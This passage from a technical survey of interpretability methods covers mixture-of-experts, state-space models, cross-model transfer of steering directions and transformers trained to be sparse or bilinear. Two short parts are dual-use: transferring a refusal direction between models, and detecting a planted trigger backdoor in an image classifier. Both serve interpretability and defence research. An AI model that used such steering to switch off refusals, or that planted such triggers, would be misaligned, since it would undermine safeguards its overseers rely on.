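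This is the clearest sign so far that routed neurons can be unusually specific, although Shabalin and Piotrowski call it preliminary. The cause could be the width of the layer rather than routing, because a Gemma 4 layer has about nine times as many routed neurons as a Gemma 3 4B layer has neurons, and a dense layer that wide might also have neurons for rare phrases. The result also casts some doubt on whether classifier scores measure how clear a neuron's meaning is. In five of the six layers tested, the best single neurons in Qwen 3 4B detected the phrases more accurately on average than Gemma 4's routed neurons did, yet almost none of them had the phrase in the text that activated them most.

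Neurons that matter for a given prompt are often harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski built neuron attribution graphs for Gemma 4 on 23 short prompts and added up each expert's influence on the output. The top two routed experts in a layer had more than half of the routed experts' total influence. In most layers, however, the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts together, and in the last five layers pruning removed every routed neuron from the graphs. They also read a handful of graphs from two Qwen models by hand. Many layers had one dominant expert whose neurons shared a theme, but the shared expert's neurons were also important and were largely polysemantic. If this holds generally, much of an MoE model's computation happens in a part that works like an ordinary dense layer.

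With so many neurons, training a transcoder may not be worthwhile. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 units if positive and negative activations count separately, and a typical transcoder has about 262,000 features. In principle, such a transcoder could copy almost every unit and learn nothing new. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder also didn't replace the neurons well, since it had features for only 25.6 per cent of them, or 44 per cent when they initialized its features to the neurons' own directions.

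### What a whole expert does

Herbst and colleagues also treated an entire expert as the unit of explanation. For each expert, they collected the texts on which it contributed most to the residual stream and had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX. A second language model then used the description to pick out texts on which the expert was active, and its F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts.

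They checked the descriptions by writing new sentences in which a given OLMoE expert should run on one word and promote another. The router consistently chose the expected expert, though the chance of picking it at random was only one in eight. In most cases that expert was also among the eight that contributed most to the promoted word, but this adds little, because only eight experts run at a time and any chosen expert is one of them. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time, less than the 87.5 per cent expected by chance.

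Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that most experts have no single role. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one group if it had a single subject, and into 16.6 on average if the features were random. The actual averages were 10.8 groups in a layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One expert responded to herbs and spices as well as C preprocessor directives.

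Lasy and colleagues suggest two explanations for why training would produce such an expert. The first is that unrelated subjects rarely appear together, so they can share an expert's neurons with little interference. This is the usual argument for superposition, applied to experts. If this is right, routing could encourage polysemantic neurons as well as prevent them. The second is that developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so when a batch covers few subjects, the router has to divide each subject among many experts. This is less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches contain four million tokens and presumably cover many subjects.

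Counting groups can also overstate how many jobs an expert does. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, C and citations does one job, but its features could fall into three groups. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts may group tokens by the operation they need instead of by subject, and leave this possibility for later work.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams scored their descriptions. Half of the test texts that Herbst and colleagues used were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. According to Lasy and colleagues, the positive examples were also those on which the expert was most active. In their own test, 15 per cent of the texts were positive, and always answering "yes" would have scored 0.26:

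| Source of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Texts with the expert's largest contributions (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| SAE features that predict routing (Lasy and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Experts therefore resemble neurons in dense models, which are also easiest to interpret when they are most active. Lasy and colleagues' descriptions cover more of an expert's behaviour, but producing them requires a trained autoencoder, and they combine up to 45 features, so they take longer to read.

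### State-space and recurrent models

A state-space model (SSM) replaces attention with a state of fixed size that it updates at every token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

$A_t$ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ how it adds the new input, and $C_t$ how it computes its output from the state. In Mamba, the best-known SSM for text, all three depend on the current input, partly through a step size $\Delta_t$ that controls how strongly the input updates the state.

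A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, and each head computes weights over them. Mamba keeps only $h_t$, which mixes all the earlier tokens together, and never computes weights over positions. So there is no attention pattern to look at. Substituting each state into the next does recover something similar:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \big(C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s\big)\, x_s .$$

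The term in brackets is the effective weight of token $s$ at position $t$. For example, if the state is a single number, $B$ and $C$ equal 1, and the state keeps half of its value at the second token and 0.8 of it at the third, the output after three tokens is $0.4x_1 + 0.8x_2 + x_3$.

These weights are harder to interpret than attention weights. They don't have to sum to one, they can be negative, and every channel of a layer has its own set. Mamba-130M has 1,536 channels per layer, while GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer. Each weight can also depend on more tokens. An attention score depends on the vectors at two positions, so QK attribution can explain it with pairs of features. In the example, the first token's weight of 0.4 is 0.5 × 0.8, so it depends on what the model did at the second and third tokens. In a long text, hundreds of tokens could contribute to the product for one weight.

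However, the update is linear once $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ are fixed, so researchers can freeze them as they freeze attention patterns. ARC's 432-parameter RNN applies a ReLU at every step, which makes it harder to unroll.

Researchers were studying recurrent networks long before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that extracted finite-state machines from these networks, and studies from 2015 and 2016 that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line length. They also list basic open questions about current SSMs, including how the state stores information, whether it uses superposition, and how to trace causes from one update to the next.

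Mamba still has a residual stream, so methods that only read or change the stream carry over most easily. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) cite work that applied the tuned lens and steering vectors to Mamba, located facts in it, traced information flow with ablations, and looked for circuits it shares with transformers. They say this research has led to few practical improvements in state-space models.

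They made their own attempt to improve performance by steering. They used a parameter decomposition method to find a layer that seemed to limit the flow of information, then multiplied selected activations there by 2 or 5. This raised performance by an average of 8.27 per cent over seven SSMs and six benchmarks, without tuning for any particular benchmark. However, the selection procedure picked 668 of the 768 candidates in Mamba. Amplifying almost everything in a layer shows that the layer's scale matters but doesn't isolate a mechanism.

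The same problem affects their test of factual knowledge. On prompts about capital cities, disrupting the selected parts of Mamba raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the answer, from 40 to 231. A similar intervention on a small transformer lowered perplexity from 121 to 79. Mohan and colleagues conclude that Mamba stores facts in relatively few overlapping parts. But worse answers are to be expected if the intervention disrupted most of a layer in Mamba. The transformer improved on seven of the nine kinds of fact, which suggests that the intervention on it missed the parts that store them.

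### Features in Mamba and Pythia

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mamba-130M learns the same features as Pythia-70M, a small transformer. Using ten million tokens of Wikipedia, they took sparse autoencoder features from the middle of each model and matched every Mamba feature to its closest Pythia feature. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features were active by the number on which at least one was. They counted a score above 0.35 as aligned, and 99.98 per cent of the Mamba features met that threshold.

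That figure is much weaker than it sounds. The highest score for any feature was only 0.41. If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, they share about 580 of them at a score of 0.41 and about 520 at a score of 0.35. Nagaraj and colleagues also chose the threshold after seeing the scores, nearly all of which lie between 0.35 and 0.41.

They also had no baseline from random pairs, which could change the conclusion. Two unrelated features that are each active on 57 per cent of tokens would score 0.40 by chance. Autoencoder features should be active on far fewer tokens than that, but the range of scores is oddly narrow and needs checking.

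The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Each Mamba feature was therefore matched against a much larger set, which raises the scores. Features were also matched only from Mamba to Pythia, so at least 20,480 Pythia features were never a best match, and some of these could represent things that Mamba lacks.

Unequal dictionary sizes could also explain the difference that Nagaraj and colleagues found. One Mamba feature was active on timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens in school grades, while its Pythia match was active only on the line break after a timestamp. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated details, but a smaller dictionary would also tend to combine them, whatever the model does. Their general conclusion may still be right, because a separate study they cite used correlations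 and found broad similarity between Mamba and Pythia features, but the 99.98 per cent figure adds little support to it.

### Grouped-query attention

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own query, key, value and output matrices. Grouped-query attention gives each head its own queries but makes several heads share keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates long texts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 heads and eight sets of keys and values. For a head $h$ in group $g$, the two circuits are

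$$W_{QK}^{h} = (W_Q^{h})^\top W_K^{g}, \qquad W_{OV}^{h} = W_O^{h}\, W_V^{g} .$$

Both circuits still exist for every head, so the methods built on them still apply, but the heads are less independent. Four heads in a group can attend to different positions and write in different directions, but they all read the same value vector from any given position. Changing a shared key or value affects the whole group, so researchers have to intervene on queries or outputs to study one head alone.

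Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report that single attention heads matter less in models with grouped-query attention than in models with multi-head attention. They set the output of one head at a time to zero, at three depths in each of six models, and counted how often the model's answer changed on 30 problems it had solved correctly. Zeroing the most important head changed 43 to 63 per cent of answers in the four models they label multi-head, and 20 per cent in the two they label grouped-query. They warn that findings about heads in multi-head models may not transfer to grouped-query models.

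The evidence for this contrast is poor. With 30 problems, 20 per cent is six answers. Zeroing one head also removes more of a layer in a model with few heads, and Usama and Chang acknowledge that it disrupts the residual stream broadly. A worse problem is that three of the four models labelled "multi-head" share keys and values between heads. Two are from the Qwen2.5 family, which uses grouped-query attention, and the third is the first Gemma 2B, in which all the heads share one set. SmolLM, at 47 per cent, is the only real multi-head model. The five models that share keys and values range from 20 to 63 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show that sharing them makes single heads less important.

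### Convolutional networks

Barez and colleagues trace circuit analysis to work on convolutional image models, starting with Zeiler and Fergus, who found in 2014 that early layers detect edges and later ones detect more complex patterns. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described parts of InceptionV1, an image classifier, as features connected by understandable algorithms, and called these parts circuits.

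A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. A filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right. On a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, it gives 0, 1, 1, 0 at the four inner positions, so it detects the edge in the middle. Someone who understands the filter at one position understands it everywhere. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, while a fully connected layer between two 100 × 100 pixel grids has 100 million. The fully connected layer also need not treat two corners of the image alike.

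Transformers save work in the same way by reusing their weights at every token position. Sharing weights helps most when the copies run in parallel, unlike in a recurrent network, where each step feeds into the next.

Convolutional networks have no attention heads, so QK and OV circuits don't apply to them. Barez and colleagues think local filters may produce more modular circuits than transformers have, but they note that few large studies have examined superposition and circuits in modern convolutional networks.

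### Carrying a tool from one model to another

Researchers usually start their analysis again with each new model, even when moving from one standard transformer to another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether this is necessary. They used 11 models from five families, ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters, and ran the same prompts through both models in a pair. They then fitted a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's and used it to carry over a direction found in the first model, such as one that makes a model refuse requests.

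They measured success as recovery, which is the carried direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the second model's own direction. If the model's own direction makes it refuse an extra 80 per cent of harmless prompts, and the carried direction an extra 43 per cent, recovery is 54 per cent. Recovery averaged 54 per cent for maps fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised the average to 102 per cent. Random directions recovered at most 1 per cent, so the effect was specific to the carried direction.

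Adding unlabelled questions with candidate answers raised the score from 16 to 88 per cent for a direction that picks out correct answers to science questions. With suitable prompts, the refusal direction transferred as well between model families as within them. A direction from a Llama model with one billion parameters worked almost perfectly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

The choice of prompts matters because a linear map can learn only about directions in which its fitting data vary. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score,

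$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X,$$

where $\delta$ is the direction to carry, the rows of $X$ are the first model's activations with their average subtracted, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights in the map. Suppose that the stream has two coordinates, that their squared values in $X$ sum to 99 and 0.25, that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and that $\lambda = 1$. A direction along the first coordinate has a coverage of 99/100 = 0.99. Along the second it is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the map shrinks that direction to a fifth of its proper size. In the refusal experiments, maps with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent.

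This explains why maps fitted on one subject failed on others in a previous study by members of the same team. In the new experiments, maps fitted on one subject explained about half of the variance on that subject ($R^2 = 0.48$), but on other subjects they did worse than always predicting the average ($R^2 = -1.94$). A single map fitted on all nine subjects had an $R^2$ of 0.47. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2 per cent of the refusal effect.

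Other failures are still unexplained. Armstrong and colleagues cite Syed, who transferred a direction for misaligned behaviour between four model families and found that random directions changed behaviour about as much. They also cite Agarwal's finding that steering across designs worked less well in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues saw no such drop in their own two smallest models.

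Usama and Chang infer that findings about how models process input should transfer to other models, while findings about reasoning circuits probably won't. They compared 14 models with a similarity score that is 1 for representations with the same geometry. The average was 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer became detectable and 0.274 afterwards. However, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that two models have learned the same thing, because untrained models with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612).

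Carrying a direction from one model to another saves more work for some directions than for others. Carrying over a refusal direction saves almost nothing, because the 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts are enough to find one in the second model from scratch, with 97 per cent recovery. The transfer's success is mainly evidence that the models represent refusal in corresponding ways. For correct answers to science questions, carrying a direction over does replace labelled data, because the best direction Armstrong and colleagues could find in the second model without labels did worse than the model's ordinary answers.

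Armstrong and colleagues tested 11 models, all dense transformers, and each tool was a single direction. They didn't test sparse autoencoder features or circuits, which take far more work to find, and they expect these may need a different kind of map.

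## Transformers trained to be easier to interpret

A transformer could be hard to interpret because of its parts, or because ordinary training uses those parts so densely. In a standard model, each neuron has a weight for every coordinate of the residual stream, and each head gives at least a little attention to every position it can reach. Several groups have kept the basic design but restricted how a model may use it. If their models are much easier to interpret, density is a large part of what makes standard transformers hard to interpret.

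### One weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. After each training step they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix, and over the first half of training they gradually lowered the number they kept. The sparsest models ended with about one non-zero weight in 1,000. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes training less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

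The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single entries of a head's queries, keys or values, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the non-zero weights between them.

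To find a circuit, they learned a number $\tau_i$ for every node and replaced the node's activation $x_i$ with

$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ \bar{x}_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the training data. The search minimises the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node it keeps.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and works as follows:

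1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at either kind of opening quote. Another is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key. Its query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening quote.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies a positive number for a double quote and a negative number for a single one.
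4. The output weights turn a positive number into a higher logit for the double quote, and a negative number into a higher logit for the single quote.

For example, suppose the opening quote has a score of 5 and 20 other tokens have a score of 0. The opening quote then gets an attention weight of $e^5/(e^5 + 20) \approx 0.88$. If its value is 1 or −1 and the other values are 0, the head outputs 0.88 or −0.88.

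The two neurons and the head's key and value entries have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections aren't used for this task. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

A second circuit let Gao and colleagues predict the model's mistakes. To choose between "]" and "]]", the model marks every opening bracket, and one head averages the marks over the whole text. A later head predicts "]]" if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 40 tokens average only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for one bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it close a flat list with "]]" by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those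 models count brackets in a similar way.

On average across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times larger in a dense model than in the sparse model with the same pretraining loss. Some of the gap arises because Gao and colleagues mainly measure size in edges, and two nodes that could be connected in a dense model almost always are. Still, a person interpreting a circuit has less to explain when it has fewer edges.

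Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model without changing the number of non-zero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better.

### How far to trust the circuits

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the model's actual computations. Gao and colleagues' tests don't rule this out. Ablating a circuit's nodes in the full model badly damages the model's performance on the task, so those nodes matter. The test of whether they are sufficient on their own is weaker, because mean ablation fixes all the other nodes at their mean activations.

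Suppose a node outside the circuit adds 1 to the correct logit on half the inputs and subtracts 1 on the other half. Pruning replaces the node's contribution with its average, 0, so the pruned circuit runs without interference present in the full model. A stricter test would give the omitted nodes their values from random texts, and Gao and colleagues found this much harder to pass in early experiments. They also refit the scale and offset of the logits after pruning, and they aren't sure this step is justified.

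Some researchers start from single weights instead of tasks. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a project by Arnau Marin Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim on the model OpenAI released. The two set one weight to zero, measure how much the predictions change across many samples of code, and try to write a short program that predicts when the weight matters. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses an automated pipeline to test such explanations on the full training distribution, which avoids the problem of a circuit that fits only a narrow set of prompts.

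Even in transformers trained to be easier to interpret, one neuron can have two meanings. Lin and colleagues show a neuron that activates most positively on the Python keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted".

### Bridges to a dense model

Weight-sparse models are unlikely to replace dense ones in deployment, so Gao and colleagues tried to use one to explain an existing dense model. They trained a new sparse model to match the dense one, and a pair of maps, called bridges, before every attention and MLP layer. One map converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and the other converts it back.

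Matching activations alone would not make the two models compute things in the same way, so Gao and colleagues also ran hybrids that start in one model, pass through a bridge and finish in the other. They trained the sparse model to keep the hybrids' predictions close to the dense model's. There are $2^L$ ways to mix two models with $L$ layers, but they trained only on hybrids that switch once.

A bridge can carry a change from the sparse model to the dense one. If a readable channel in the sparse model has the value $c$ on one prompt and $c'$ on a contrasting prompt, the change to the dense model is

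$$\delta = \alpha\,(c' - c)\,r,$$

where $r$ is the bridge's direction for that channel and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Gao and colleagues took a channel that distinguishes single from double quotes and gave it its single-quote value on a double-quoted string. After the bridge carried this change over, the four-layer dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote.

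In another test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's predictions changed as expected, but less sharply. These results suggest that the bridges had found directions that the dense model uses, at least for these two properties. They are weaker evidence that the dense model has a matching circuit, since it could calculate the same properties in a more tangled way.

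### Eight neurons at a time

Instead of limiting the weights, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit how many neurons can be active. Their MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big),$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With $K = 3$, for example, activations of 5, 0.2, 3, 1 and 4 would become 5, 0, 3, 0 and 4. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each layer and keeps eight of them per token. This is the same form as a transcoder, but here it is the model's own layer, so there is no error of approximation.

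They trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The models had various widths and values of $K$, and some had no limit on active neurons. To score a model, they had a language model describe what activates each of 100 random neurons, then use the description to sort 20 new examples into active and silent ones. The score is the share it got right:

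| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit per token | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest dense model | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The comparison at equal width best separates the effect of density from that of architecture, because both models have the same number of layers, heads and neurons. Width alone raised the score a little, and limiting the number of active neurons raised it much more. Part of the gain may come from the sparse neurons being active so rarely (on one token in 1,000 on average), since a neuron that responds only to a few phrases can be described briefly. But researchers also want neurons that can be described briefly.

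The individual neurons often respond to something very specific, such as loud noises, the moral at the end of a story, or the punctuation just before a character discovers something surprising.

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. When all but 11 neurons were set to zero, the model kept about 95 per cent of that probability. Some of the 11 respond to words such as "for" and "something", others respond to signs of hunger, and the rest promote verbs, including "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

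Across 16 prompts, the median circuit that kept 95 per cent of the probability had 12 neurons. The smallest had three and the largest 49, and on one prompt even 50 weren't enough. These circuits can miss much of the mechanism. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90 per cent of the original probability, so other neurons could evidently do the same job. The method also leaves all the attention heads in place, so it doesn't explain how they bring together the words that the neurons respond to.

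### The price of sparsity in width

Limiting the number of active neurons makes predictions worse, but a wider layer can compensate. Across the 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss with

$$\text{loss} \approx 1.696 \, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, which was 256. To keep the loss constant when $K$ falls, $M$ has to grow by the same factor raised to the power of about 0.4. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 therefore requires a layer about $8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$ times as wide.

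The drawback is greater for someone starting from a dense model. In the table above, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. It also has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight, so sparsity doesn't reduce the computation in the first matrix multiplication. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models already make layers 8 to 64 times wider without a matching increase in computation, which suggests a way to avoid the extra computation.

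Very sparse, wide layers also leave more neurons unused. With 16,384 neurons and $K = 8$, 22.9 per cent almost never became active, compared with 3.5 per cent in the main model. The main model has only five layers and was trained on stories with simple language and plots, so there is no evidence yet that neurons for abstract reasoning or factual knowledge would be as easy to interpret.

### Mixing clear neurons back together

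The Sparse Transformer's neurons are already fairly readable, so researchers can use them to check the results of other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on its middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. They then matched every neuron's output direction to the closest feature. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the autoencoder.

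The transcoder's advantage persisted when the number of active features or the rule for choosing them changed, so it didn't come only from having the same form as the layer. However, a method that could in principle copy the layer exactly still fell well short of a perfect match. A feature in an ordinary model's transcoder may therefore only approximate whatever unit the model uses.

They also ran the process in reverse by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. The dense layer imitated it well, with an error of about 8 per cent of the output's variance. They then measured each dense neuron's average activity when each sparse neuron was on. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of a typical dense neuron's total. A typical sparse neuron's total was concentrated on about 20 dense neurons.

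One dense neuron combined four unrelated patterns: parts of the body after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Its sparse counterparts were separate neurons, each with one pattern. This is the process the superposition hypothesis proposes, observed in a model trained on real sentences rather than artificial features. The dense neurons' weights resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

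The figure of 150 is less certain than the mixing itself. Eight sparse neurons are on at every token, so the dense activity measured for one of them includes activity caused by the other seven. This could make each dense neuron look more mixed than it is. The same problem affects the finding that sparse neurons that often activate together tend to share dense neurons, because the measure automatically gives such pairs some overlap. A dense layer trained to copy a sparse one may also be organised differently from a layer that learns language directly.

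### Bilinear layers

A sparse layer gives researchers less to read, but its neurons still switch on and off depending on the input. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues remove the switching instead. A bilinear layer is a gated layer like Llama's, but without the SiLU function:

$$y = P\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer isn't linear, because doubling $x$ multiplies the output by four, but each neuron is now just a sum of products of pairs of inputs. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are neuron $a$'s rows of $W$ and $V$, and $c_a$ is its weight on some output of interest, that output is

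$$\sum_a c_a (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_a \frac{c_a}{2}\big(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top\big).$$

The matrix $Q$ fully describes the layer's effect on that output for every possible input, whereas a ReLU layer needs a separate matrix for each on-off pattern of its neurons.

The next step is to split $Q$ into eigenvectors $q_i$, which are perpendicular directions of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

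$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i (q_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

Take two neurons, $(x_1 + x_2)\,x_1$ and $(x_1 + x_2)\,x_2$, and an output that adds them. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has one eigenvalue of 2, for the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and one of 0. The output is therefore $(x_1 + x_2)^2$. For the input $(3, 1)$, the neurons hold 12 and 4, and the output is 16. Someone who studied the neurons separately would find two slightly odd units, while the eigenvectors show a single simple computation. For standard normal inputs, the average output is the sum of the diagonal entries of $Q$, which is 2 here, and finding it requires no sampling or approximation.

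Pearce and colleagues first applied this to small classifiers of handwritten digits, with one bilinear layer and no attention. For the digit 5, the two most important eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by 0.01 per cent. Without running the model, the researchers also used the eigenvectors to design patterns that made it misread images. When a model was trained without noise added to the images, however, many eigenvectors were concentrated on a few stray pixels near the edge.

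In a language model, it is harder to know which outputs to analyse. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features for this, so the method no longer relied on the weights alone. In a six-layer model trained on TinyStories, they examined a feature that promotes words such as "good" after a negation. It depended mainly on features for words such as "not" appearing together with features that normally promote words such as "bad". Predictions from two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activations, or 0.76 when counting only cases where the feature was active.

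They picked this example because it was clear, but most features in three models also had correlations above 0.75 with an approximation built from two eigenvectors. These figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. For one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed.

### What bilinear models cost and allow

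Removing the non-linear function costs surprisingly little. Pearce and colleagues compared the loss of six-layer language models with three kinds of MLP layer:

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReLU gate | SiLU gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

An existing model can also be converted. In one experiment, the SiLU function was gradually removed from the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama during 400 million tokens of further training. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that had the same extra training but kept SiLU, and the gap was still shrinking.

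Attention needs a bigger change. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, replaced the softmax with a product of two scores,

$$A_{ij} = (q_i \cdot k_j)(q'_i \cdot k'_j),$$

using two sets of queries and keys. Positions no longer compete, so a new token can't lower the weight of an old one whose vectors stay the same. That removes one of the main difficulties in explaining an attention pattern. But the weights can be negative and needn't sum to one, so they are harder to read as shares of attention.

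In models with about 500 million parameters, the version with bilinear MLP and attention layers needed about 4 per cent more data than the ordinary version to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better, because the bilinear heads had extra parameters and the ordinary heads ran on better-optimised code. Smaller bilinear models did much worse, possibly because Riggs used settings that others had tuned for standard attention at that size.

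If every layer consists of sums and products, the whole network is a polynomial. Each bilinear MLP layer doubles the polynomial's degree, so ten in a row have a degree of 1,024, with too many terms to write out. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid writing out the terms by comparing two such networks one layer at a time. Their similarity score is exactly 1 only if one network's output is always a positive multiple of the other's, however differently their weights are arranged.

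They tested the score on a hidden backdoor. They trained a classifier of house-number photographs further, stamping a small black diamond on 10 per cent of the images and labelling those images "9". Comparing the model's outputs on clean images before and after this training did not reveal the change, but the new score detected it and traced it to the output for 9. The method needs an earlier copy of the model, and it shows where the two copies differ without explaining what either one computes. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues doubt that any practical measure could meet the same standard for ordinary networks.

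The same algebra applies to the digit classifiers, which have no attention, and to Riggs's models, which are complete transformers. This suggests that non-linear functions are a bigger obstacle to this kind of exact analysis than attention or a residual stream.

### Fewer connections between tokens

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with trained models and removed as much attention as they could. The softmax gives every position a positive weight, however small, so they added a gate that can close a connection completely:

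$$\text{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(G_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}} .$$

$A_{ij}$ is the usual attention weight and $G_{ij}$ is 1 (open) or 0 (closed). If two positions have weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and only the first gate is open, the head outputs 0.88 times the first value. The probability that a gate is open depends only on the two positions it connects, while the weight $A_{ij}$ also depends on the competing positions.

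Further training minimised the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the loss. It increased the pressure towards sparsity while the loss was below the limit and reduced it when the loss rose above. For GPT-2 small, the limit was 3.50, compared with an original loss of 3.48, and only 0.22 per cent of the connections stayed open. That leaves fewer than ten connections per head for the 64-token texts used in the experiment. For OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters, the limit was 2.29, compared with an original loss of 2.25, and 0.44 per cent stayed open.

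This also made circuits simpler. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads and MLP layers that accounted for 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. In the sparse models, these circuits had up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. When the task was to copy a sequence of letters, the remaining heads in GPT-2 clearly showed the pattern of induction heads. Fewer heads also carried each link between cross-layer transcoder features, which makes attribution graphs easier to trace through attention.

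The training limits the number of connections but not how much information each one carries. Some of the complexity may therefore have moved into the information the heads copy, and counting connections wouldn't reveal this.

### The objection from size and cost

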